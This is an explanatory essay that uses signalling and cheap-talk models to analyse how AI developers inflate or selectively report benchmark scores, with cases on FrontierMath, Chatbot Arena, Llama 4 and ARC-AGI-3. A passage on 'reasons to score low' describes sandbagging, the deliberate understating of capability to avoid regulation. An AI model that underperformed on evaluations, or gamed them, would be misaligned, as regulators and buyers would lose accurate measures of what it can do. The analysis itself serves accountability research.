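# Strategic misreporting of AI evaluation scores, and whether noise or disclosure rules can deter it

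## What makes a published evaluation score credible?

AI developers usually publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often questions with known answers, plus a rule for turning a model's responses into a number. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 80% on a benchmark of mathematics problems. An engineering firm considering buying access sees the score but cannot rerun the test, because the developer has not disclosed the prompts and settings. The developer benefits from a high score however good the model is, and it can raise the score without improving the model. The firm has to decide how much, if at all, the reported score should change its opinion of the model.

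### Developer, evaluator and reader

The developer is the party whose model gets the score. The evaluator designs or runs the test. The reader is anyone who acts on the published number, such as a buyer, an investor or a regulator.

The developer, the evaluator and the reader of a score know different things. The developer knows what it trained the model on, how many versions it tried and how the model does on internal tests, so it has the best idea of the model's quality, meaning the ability the score is supposed to measure. The evaluator knows the questions and the scoring rule but rarely the training data. The reader has only the score and any documentation that comes with it. Economists call this asymmetric information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001) gives the example of managers and boards, who know more than shareholders about a firm's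 profitability.

Developers, evaluators and readers also want different things from a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, describes high scores as a marketing tool that helps developers attract customers and investors and show that their model beats its competitors. An evaluator wants people to use its benchmark. In the simplest case it does not care which model wins, but many benchmarks come from within the industry, so it may. The reader wants an accurate estimate, because it loses money both by buying a weak model and by passing over a strong one.

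Readers seldom put in the resources to check a published score, as Eriksson and colleagues note, and a proper check needs the original evaluation code and every detail of the set-up. In one analysis they cite, only four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. Readers also cannot normally redesign the test. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) builds this limit into its model, in which the score (a public benchmark, for instance) typically belongs to someone other than the party that uses it to make a decision, and that party controls only the decision.

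### Credibility as a change in belief

A score is credible if it should change a rational reader's estimate of quality. Suppose the reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the test has only two possible results, 80% and 60%. Under honest testing, a strong developer's model gets 80% nine times in ten, and a weak developer's model gets it twice in ten. If quality is defined as the average score over many honest tests, it is 78% for the strong model and 64% for the weak one. Before seeing a score, the reader therefore estimates quality at the midpoint, 71%.

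Now the developer publishes 80%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{strong} \mid 80\%) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

Out of 100 such developers, 45 strong ones and 10 weak ones would publish this figure, so 45 in 55 of the publishers are strong. The reader's estimate of quality rises from 71% to about 75.5%. If weak developers find ways to reach 80% more often without improving their models, the same published number moves the reader less:

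| How often a weak developer publishes 80% | Probability that the developer is strong | Reader's estimate of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times in 10 | 82% | 75.5% |
| 6 times in 10 | 60% | 72.4% |
| 9 times in 10 | 50% | 71.0% |

In the last row, the score is useless to the reader, even though the strong developers who publish 80% have earned it. A score's credibility therefore depends on who else would have published the same figure, so even a true score can lack it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes how people judge ordinary claims in much the same way, by asking "Why would she want me to think that?"

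The reader's starting opinion also matters. In the honest case, a reader who gave the developer a one in ten chance of being strong would move to one in three. That reader finds the score credible but still thinks the developer is probably weak. A score can raise the reader's estimate only if some other result would have lowered it. In the honest case, for example, a published 60% would cut the probability of a strong developer to 11%.

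### Gaming, misreporting and accident

Imagine four weak developers, each with a model of quality 64%, who all publish 80%.

One developer trained its model on practice problems that copy the benchmark's topics and format, so the model learned those more than it learned mathematics. This is gaming, which means any action that raises a score by more than it raises quality, whether or not it breaks a rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes training on the test questions from the subtler practice of choosing training examples that closely resemble them, and finds effects similar to memorisation in both cases. The published 80% is still a true report of how the model performed on the test.

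Misreporting, a narrower notion than gaming, means publishing a score that is false, or that is chosen or described so that it misleads. A developer misreports if its model scores 60% and it publishes 80%. It also misreports if it lets its model try every question fifty times and publishes the result beside a rival's single-attempt score without disclosing the difference.

Another developer ran the test ten times and published the best run. Economists call it selective disclosure when someone publishes true results and withholds less favourable ones. If a weak developer has a two in ten chance of scoring 80% on each run, ten independent runs give it an 89% chance of scoring 80% at least once, close to the figure in the bottom row of the table. Selective disclosure becomes misreporting when the developer presents its best run as a typical one.

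The fourth developer did not intend to contaminate its training data, which came from the web and happened to include the benchmark's questions and answers. Eriksson and colleagues define data contamination to cover both intentional and unintentional cases, and both do readers the same harm. The distinction matters a good deal for deterring inflated scores, because a penalty cannot discourage an act that nobody chose. At most it makes developers search their data more carefully. A developer that finds the questions in its training data and publishes the score without mentioning them is then misreporting.

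### Equilibrium

How often weak developers publish 80% depends on what they gain from a high score, which depends on what readers believe about high scores. Those beliefs depend in turn on how often weak developers publish 80%. Game theorists analyse this circular dependence by looking for an equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing its behaviour if the others don't change theirs.

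Suppose readers believe that every developer with an 80% score is strong. Being seen as strong is worth $10 million to any developer, and being seen as weak is worth nothing. A strong developer can reach 80% for $2 million. If a weak developer can reach it by gaming the evaluation for $4 million, it will, and readers will stop trusting the score when they find out, so full trust is not an equilibrium. If gaming costs $12 million, weak developers won't do it because they would lose money. Readers are then right to trust the score, and full trust is an equilibrium because nobody has a reason to change.

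A game may have several equilibria, some of them implausible. Farrell and Rabin stress that "equilibrium" means any set of strategies that meets the technical conditions, and that meeting them does not by itself make the set a forecast.

### Three ways for a claim to carry information

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) compares a doctor's framed degree with a telephone message from an old friend. A doctor who forges a degree faces large penalties, whereas anyone can leave any message without penalty. Both may be informative, but for different reasons.

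Game theorists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker can make it at no expense, whether it is true or false, and nobody can verify it. Such a claim can still inform the listener if both sides want the same thing. In an example by Farrell and Rabin, a company called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing. If high and low ability are equally likely, Rayco does best to give her the undemanding job whatever she says, so a high-ability Sally misses out on the demanding job.

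Between these extremes, vague claims can be credible where precise ones cannot. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a speaker with a moderate wish to exaggerate will in effect report only which band the truth lies in. For example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the developer wants readers to think its model is 5 points better than it is, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the readers' estimate and the estimate that side prefers. Then at most three statements can be believable: "below 13", "13 to 47" and "above 47". A developer whose model is at the upper boundary, 46.7, would like readers to believe 51.7. Readers estimate 30 if they hear the middle statement and 73.3 if they hear the top one. Both estimates are 21.7 points from 51.7, so the developer gains nothing by switching.

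Benchmark scores mostly fall outside this case, since a developer facing customers wants to seem as good as possible, not just 5 points better. Sobel observes that costless messages cannot influence the listener at all when every type of speaker prefers the same response. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the same for a model of cooperation and distrust, and shows that messages become somewhat informative again if their cost differs even very slightly between types.

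Costly signalling relies on that difference in cost. In the classic model, which Sobel credits to Michael Spence, workers use education, which employers can see, to prove ability, which employers cannot see. This works if education comes more easily to able workers, even if it teaches them nothing useful for the job. The same reasoning applies to the developers above. When a score of 80% costs a strong developer $2 million and a weak one $12 million, only strong developers pay, so the score separates the two types perfectly. If gaming lowers the weak developer's cost to $4 million, both types pay and the score no longer distinguishes them.

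In an intermediate outcome, some weak developers game the benchmark, but its scores still carry information. Suppose a score is worth $10 million times the probability readers assign to the developer being strong, and gaming costs $8 million. In equilibrium, one in four weak developers games the test. Readers who see a score of 80% then believe there is an 80% chance that the developer is strong, so the score is worth $8 million and weak developers are indifferent between gaming and not gaming.

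The third possibility is evidence that the listener can check. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) studies persuasion games, in which sellers give buyers verifiable information and can withhold evidence but not forge it. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) limits the sender to either paying a certifier to confirm the true result or staying silent. Readers may then come to treat silence as bad news, a process that economists call unravelling.

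Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a range, with the cost of lying determining where a message falls. That cost may come from audits and penalties, the work of falsifying the numbers, or a dislike of lying. Real scores fall between the two ends. A self-reported score that nobody can rerun is close to cheap talk, though probably not pure cheap talk, because a developer that invents a score runs some risk that an employee will talk or a customer will notice. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) has a variant that fits this case fairly well, in which the sender shows evidence but can fabricate it at little cost because unreliable checks rarely catch a lie.

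A leaderboard, a public ranking in which the evaluator does the scoring, is closer to costly signalling because the developer has to submit a model that earns the score and cannot simply report one. How informative the rank is depends on whether a high rank is harder for weak developers to earn and whether the rules let developers choose which of their submissions to show.

An independent rerun, in which a third party tests the same model on the same benchmark, comes closest to checkable evidence. The developer can refuse access but cannot forge the result. However, a rerun confirms only the score, which may still be a poor guide to quality, since a model that has memorised the questions will score just as well when a third party tests it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, labels each score as first-party, third-party or collaborative and flags those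 that only the developer has reported. These labels help a reader judge how easily the developer could have made up the score, but they do not rule out gaming.

### Reasons to score low

A developer sometimes wants a low score. The EU AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is near such a threshold may prefer to stay under it. Eriksson and colleagues describe deliberately understating a model's capability, for instance to avoid safety regulation, as a form of "sandbagging". Checkable evidence helps less against understatement than against exaggeration. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove her skill by playing well but cannot prove a lack of skill by playing badly, since the listener may suspect she is doing it on purpose. A high score on a sound test likewise shows that a model can do the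 tasks, but a model with a low score may be able to do them too.

Most developers face customers and regulators at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that when a speaker has reasons to lie to two audiences in opposite directions, a public claim can be credible even if neither audience would believe it in private. Suppose that by telling the truth instead of passing for weak, a strong developer gains 5 from customers and loses 3 to the regulator. By telling the truth instead of passing for strong, a weak developer loses 2 in sales and saves 4 in compliance costs. The weak developer would exaggerate if it spoke only to customers, and the strong one would understate if it spoke only to the regulator. When both audiences hear the same statement, each type of developer comes out 2 ahead by telling the truth, so the claim is credible.

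If the strong developer's regulatory loss rises from 3 to 6, the developer does better by pretending to be weak, and the public claim is no longer credible. The claim also loses credibility if a developer can confidentially give the regulator one set of results and advertise another.

### Commitment

Some remedies for gaming work only if the party applying them can commit, meaning that it can fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when breaking it would later be better. Suppose an evaluator announces that it will rerun one in ten published scores and expose any that it cannot reproduce. If developers believe the announcement, they report honestly, so the reruns will find nothing and the evaluator would rather save the money. Developers who foresee this will not believe the announcement. The announcement is more credible if the evaluator has already paid an outside laboratory for the reruns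 under a contract it cannot cancel.

Before a test, developers may want to commit to publishing every result, because that would make the good ones more credible. But after a bad result they would prefer to say nothing, and readers know it. Still, a speaker does not always do worse without commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) cites a finding by Kamenica and Lin on standard cheap-talk games with finitely many actions and states. They found that, as a rule, the speaker can do as well without commitment if and only if some optimal plan with commitment involves no randomness, so that each state of the world leads to one definite action by the listener. The paper proves a similar result for evidence that a speaker can withhold but not forge.

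## How do developers raise or select the scores they publish?

Between collecting training data and announcing a model, a developer makes many choices that can raise the model's benchmark scores. It can train the model on the benchmark's questions or similar ones, test many versions and publish the best, leave out benchmarks on which the model does poorly, or choose the test conditions. Some of these choices are ordinary engineering, and a reader can rarely detect any of them from the score alone.

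### Training on the test questions

The most direct method is to train the model on the benchmark's questions and answers. A model that has been trained on a problem and its answer often enough can reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem, so its score partly measures memory. Readers can't detect this from the score alone. An evaluator has a better chance if it withholds some questions from the developer, because a model that has memorised the others should do worse on those.

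This check works only if the developer doesn't have the answers. That is why the funding of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, caused a dispute. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and claimed it could solve over 25% of the problems, while rival models solved less than 2%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

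A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that nobody had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said that OpenAI's contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions (Fortune, 2025). He added on LessWrong that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on them.

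Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* added that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch was still finalising that set, so it could not yet be used to check the o3 claim. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, but conceded that it had not done so systematically. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at the time that he personally believed the 25% figure, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

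When OpenAI announced the score, readers did not know that it had privileged access to the benchmark. Nobody has shown that it trained o3 on the problems, but access can help even a developer that keeps a promise not to train on them. Several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a developer with the answers can run the benchmark as often as it likes during development and keep whichever design changes raise the score, so the final model is tailored to the benchmark.

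Epoch AI has since published what OpenAI can see of FrontierMath. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the benchmark's main part (Tiers 1–3) and solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest part (Tier 4) with their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it could not, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting".

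These results count against heavy memorisation, but they don't rule out a moderate amount. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the 10-point difference in the main part has a margin of error of about 15 points. The hidden problems may also be easier than the others, which would mask any benefit from having seen the answers. Running other developers' models on both groups would help test this, since those developers have seen neither.

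### Training on the same kind of task

A developer can train a model on questions that resemble the test questions without using the test questions themselves. The model learns the test's format, its common topics and the kind of answer that scores well. Some of what it learns may be real skill, so perhaps only part of the rise in its score is due to gaming. *The Benchmark Trap* gives SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, as a suspected example.

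*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The operators turn millions of these "battles" into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of the opponents. Some prompts recur, which can make the test easier to prepare for than its open format suggests. Of the prompts that visitors entered in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025.

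The team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. It then compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and another AI model judged the answers. It also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
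|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed the same or declined slightly. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the result does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the live ones. That correlation offers limited support because it describes ordinary models, and a model trained specifically on Arena prompts might please ArenaHard's AI judge more than it pleases people.

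Arena's operators also see nothing wrong with such training. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". They are right if quality means pleasing the people who vote on Arena, but the extra points may overstate how useful the model is to a firm that wants it to summarise contracts.

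Some developers can prepare better than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the study understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about labels, because the study separately counts models whose developers release more than the weights. Those models received another 8.9%, bringing the total to 38.6%.

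A reader can look for this kind of preparation by comparing the model's scores on several benchmarks of the same ability. A model that does very well on one benchmark but is ordinary on the rest was probably trained for that benchmark, though the benchmark could also be measuring something the others don't.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Near the end of development, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model. If it has each one scored privately and releases the one with the highest score, the published score goes up partly because some versions are better at the test, and partly because the highest of several noisy scores tends to belong to a version that was lucky. On Arena, the noise comes from the limited number of votes.

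Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let developers test private variants of their models and select which scores to publish. Their evidence covers 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' responses about their own identity. They traced 10 private variants to Google and none to academic laboratories. They traced 27 to Meta, all in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, did not contest the count of 27 in its written reply.

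How much Meta gained is much less certain, because the team could not see the private variants' scores and relied on simulations and a small experiment. The simulations assumed a family of variants with an average score of 1200. One passage of the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but another reports about 50 points from testing 20. On the leaderboard's scale, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of decided battles, and one 50 points ahead wins about 57%.

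LMArena replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, an amount the team had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning about 52% of battles. It added that the effect shrinks towards zero as votes come in after release, because a variant's early luck does not carry over to new votes.

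For the experiment, the team submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer allowed to keep the higher score would have gained 17 points and several places from that noise.

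The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of the 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in how well the versions please voters. LMArena thinks finding the better version helps both developers and users. Even after new votes remove the luck from such a score, any advantage that exists only on Arena will remain.

Private testing also gives developers data to train on. When the team tested three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

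Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the study's authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose, and LMArena was defending its own product. The two sides disagree about whether the practice was open to all developers. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024, let any developer submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. If so, Meta broke no rule by testing 27 variants, but readers of the leaderboard still had no way of knowing how many variants a developer had tested to get a score.

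Meta drew a separate complaint for ranking a different version of its model on the leaderboard from the one it released. In early April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but people who tried the public release were puzzled because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. The leaderboard version had been tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement did call it an experimental chat version, but a reader who saw only the ranking could easily assume the score belonged to the public release.

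Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard's policy as of 30 April 2026, addresses that problem but still lets developers test multiple variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently and set a public limit on variants, perhaps three at a time, but it adopted neither proposal. Arena now marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. A developer that lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it is retested.

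### Choosing which benchmarks to report

Developers can disclose scores selectively across benchmarks as well as across test runs. For example, a developer might test its model on ten benchmarks and beat its main rival on four. If it announces only those four, every score is true, but readers see its model win every comparison.

Readers have somewhat better clues to omitted benchmarks than to private variants, because they can check whether a benchmark in a rival's announcement, or in the same developer's previous one, is missing. An omission doesn't prove a bad result, since the developer may have dropped the benchmark because all recent models score near the maximum or because the questions are faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems when it revised FrontierMath in June 2026.

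A developer can also publish the score of a different model variant for each benchmark. Suppose one variant scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in programming, and another scores 62% and 78%. If the developer lists 80% and 78% under a single model name, it reports a pair of scores that neither variant achieved. A reader cannot tell unless the developer names the variant beside each score or someone reruns the tests on the released model.

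Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had faced a separate accusation in April 2025, that it trained Llama 4 on test sets, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, publicly denied. His denial and LeCun's remark can both be true. Presenting results from several variants as those of one model would be misreporting. LeCun's account is the strongest evidence that Meta did this, though it does not show which scores were affected or by how much.

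### Choosing prompts, tools, computing power and scoring rules

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions. It may do better with a prompt that tells it to plan first, with a tool for running code, or with more time to reason. A scoring rule can accept one attempt or the best of several, and can count "0.5" as correct or wrong when the answer key has "1/2". Each choice may be reasonable, but a developer that tries many combinations and reports the best result raises its score without changing the model.

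A model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, can depend heavily on the harness. This is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In the benchmark's original harness, the model had to carry information forward in short notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. On the public set of games, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

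ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, had wanted to test every developer's models on one plain harness. OpenAI argued that its own settings were fairer because its products use them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use memory features built by its developer. On the Standard harness, the score also depended heavily on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting. Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, the setting made little difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

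Astra's scores of 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% on the Standard harness are both correct. The first is more useful to a firm that plans to use those features, while a reader comparing developers on equal terms needs the second. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put 99.9% among its headline results. The press then repeated that figure beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web traces this comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits to having published it too. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The mismatched comparison added another 37 points to that already very large improvement, without anyone stating a false score.

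ARC Prize now reports and labels both results, so a reader who checks the source can see the setting. Epoch likewise publishes its FrontierMath prompt, its code and its limit on how much text a model may process per problem. Arena seems to have narrowed developers' choices slightly. Its April 2026 policy let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A later wording, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that permission.

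### When an independent test gives a different score

In April 2025 Epoch independently tested the o3 model that OpenAI had just released and found that it solved around 10% of FrontierMath, compared with the 25% or more OpenAI had announced in December, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. When Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, presented the December figure, he said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the 25% was probably an upper bound from a version with more computing power than the one the public received. The gap disappointed customers who expected 25% from the released model, but it does not show that OpenAI's original number was false.

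The ARC-AGI-3 results help to put the o3 gap in proportion:

| Model and benchmark | Higher score | Lower score | Gap in points | Known or likely differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | over 25% (OpenAI) | about 10% (Epoch AI) | about 15 | Model version, computing power, possibly other settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 38.3% (OpenAI's harness) | 13.3% (official harness) | 25 | Memory settings |
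| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games | 99.9% (ARC Prize, Provider Adapter) | 62.7% (ARC Prize, Standard) | 37.2 | Memory settings, reasoning effort |

Only the o3 row compares a developer's claim with an outsider's rerun. The largest gap in the table is between two tests of one model by the same independent organisation, which had no reason to inflate the model's score. A 15-point gap between two organisations is therefore not enough to show whether the developer cheated, chose generous settings or tested a different version.

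These cases also don't show how large such gaps usually are, because they attracted attention for their big differences, and a rerun that confirms a developer's score rarely makes the news. A fair estimate would require choosing a sample of announced scores before anyone knew the rerun results, then rerunning each evaluation under the developer's stated settings and again under a common set. The first rerun would test whether the published score was accurate, and the second would measure how much of it came from the developer's settings.

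## Can readers discount scores they expect to be inflated?

If readers knew how many points developers usually add to a score, they could subtract them. A reader who expects 10 points of inflation would treat a published 80% as 70%. Developers would generally keep inflating scores even though this would no longer fool anyone.

### When readers know the size of the inflation

Suppose each extra point in readers' estimate of a model's quality is worth $1 million to its developer, and raising the score by *b* points through gaming costs $(*b*²/20) million. Each point then costs more to add than the last. The tenth costs $0.95 million and the eleventh $1.05 million, so every developer inflates by 10 points and spends $5 million. Readers who know these figures subtract 10 points from each reported score.

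A developer whose model has a quality of 70% publishes a score of 80%, and readers subtract 10 points to get the correct estimate. If it published 70%, readers would still subtract 10 points and estimate 60%. The developer would save the $5 million it spends on gaming but lose $10 million from the lower estimate, so it inflates its score. Each developer would be $5 million better off if none of them inflated and readers took scores at face value. But any one of them could then gain $10 million by spending $5 million on gaming, so they would not all stay honest.

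*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models this problem for company profits. Managers can raise this year's profit by giving up some of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after clients. Investors can't see how much profit managers have shifted, but they can work out how much managers have an incentive to shift, and they subtract that amount from the reported profit. Stein compares the managers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would gain if both cooperated.

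The waste can be large even though investors are not fooled. With an interest rate of 10%, a manager who cares only about the company's long-run value would give up at most $1.10 next year for an extra $1 of profit today. Suppose instead that the manager will sell a tenth of his shares at today's price, and that an extra $1 of profit today raises investors' forecast for every later year by 50 cents. By Stein's formula, the manager keeps shifting profit until the last $1 added to today's profit costs the company $1.83 next year. Stein calls it a fallacy to say that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying".

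In this case, readers of benchmark scores can recover a model's true quality exactly by subtracting the inflation they expect. The developers bear the loss, because they spend money on gaming that they could have spent on better models. The waste is greatest where readers rely most on the score. Stein expects less waste at a young biotechnology company, whose current profits reveal little about its future, than at a mature firm whose profits investors watch closely.

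### When the size of the inflation varies

Readers can correct a score exactly only if they know how much the developer inflated it. Readers of Chatbot Arena didn't know this because the leaderboard did not show how many private variants each developer had tested.

Suppose half of all developers inflate their scores by 20 points, half don't inflate at all, and readers can't tell them apart. Readers who subtract the average inflation of 10 points will read a published 80% as 70%. The true score is either 80% or 60%, so their estimate is always off by 10 points, even though such estimates are correct on average.

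Readers can do somewhat better by also using what they knew beforehand. Suppose quality averages 60% and inflation averages 10 points, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10 points. Readers then expect an average developer to publish 70%. A published 80% is 10 points above that, and the surplus is as likely to come from unusual gaming as from unusual quality, so readers should credit half of it and estimate quality at 65%. The fraction they credit is the weight, written β (beta), which here is 0.5. If inflation were always exactly 10 points, the weight would be 1 and the estimate 70%.

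This discounting hurts an honest developer. If its model is average and it publishes the true score of 60%, readers see a score 10 points lower than they expected and estimate 55%.

Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) built the standard model of this problem, again for company profits. Managers have private reasons for wanting a higher, or occasionally lower, share price. Investors know how strong those reasons are on average but not for a particular manager, so they can remove only the average bias, and the rest acts as noise in the report. Nguyen's (2015) lecture slides, *Reporting Bias*, derive the main results. Investors give reported profits less weight when they are less sure of managers' motives, and more weight when inflating a report costs managers more.

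It also follows that average inflation rises when investors learn more about managers' motives, because they then react more strongly to reported profits and managers gain more from inflating them. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) contrasts this with investors learning more about the company from other sources, which makes them rely less on the manager's report and so reduces inflation. Average inflation is therefore a poor test of whether a disclosure rule has worked, since a rule that helps readers understand developers' incentives could raise inflation and still improve readers' estimates.

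In Nguyen's equations, most managers don't gain from being able to inflate their reports. A manager who wants a higher price comes out ahead on average only if his motive is more than twice as strong as the average manager's. If his motive is weaker, readers' discounting and the drawbacks of inflating outweigh what he gains. If benchmark scores work the same way, most developers would prefer a test that nobody could game.

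### Evidence from company accounts

Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, tested the central prediction using a 2006 change in US rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, made companies disclose much more about executives' pay, including the performance targets that trigger bonuses. An investor who knows that the chief executive's bonus depends on a certain profit can better judge how much the executive wants to inflate reported profit. If Fischer and Verrecchia are right, share prices should respond more strongly to profit announcements after the change.

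The rules covered financial years ending on or after 15 December 2006. Companies whose year ended in December had to comply at once, while those whose year ended in September, October or November had most of another year to do so. Ferri and colleagues compared how the two groups changed between the 2006 and 2007 financial years, using 14,509 quarterly announcements by 2,765 companies. They measured the surprise in each announcement as the gap between actual profit per share and analysts' median forecast, as a percentage of the share price, and compared it with how far the share moved, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement. Before the rules, a surprise equal to 1% of the share price moved a December company's shares by about 4.57%.

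After the rules came in, this response rose by 0.925 points in the December companies relative to the others, or about 20%. If the rules had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 80 times. The estimate gives more weight to comparison companies that resembled the December group in size, debt, industry and so on. Without this weighting, the rise was 0.648 points and the statistical evidence was weaker. The whole effect came from profitable companies. It was stronger among companies whose new disclosures the SEC had not criticised, as one would expect if better disclosure caused it.

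However, the response in the December companies rose only from 4.57 to 4.67. Nearly all of the difference came from a fall in the comparison companies, from 5.74 to 4.92. The result therefore assumes that the December companies would have seen a similar fall without the new rules. Ferri and colleagues support this by showing that the two groups had moved together in earlier years, but the comparison group supplied only 12% of the announcements, and anything else that affected those companies in 2007 could have produced the same result. The study is reasonable evidence that knowing managers' incentives helps investors, but I would not rely on the 20% figure.

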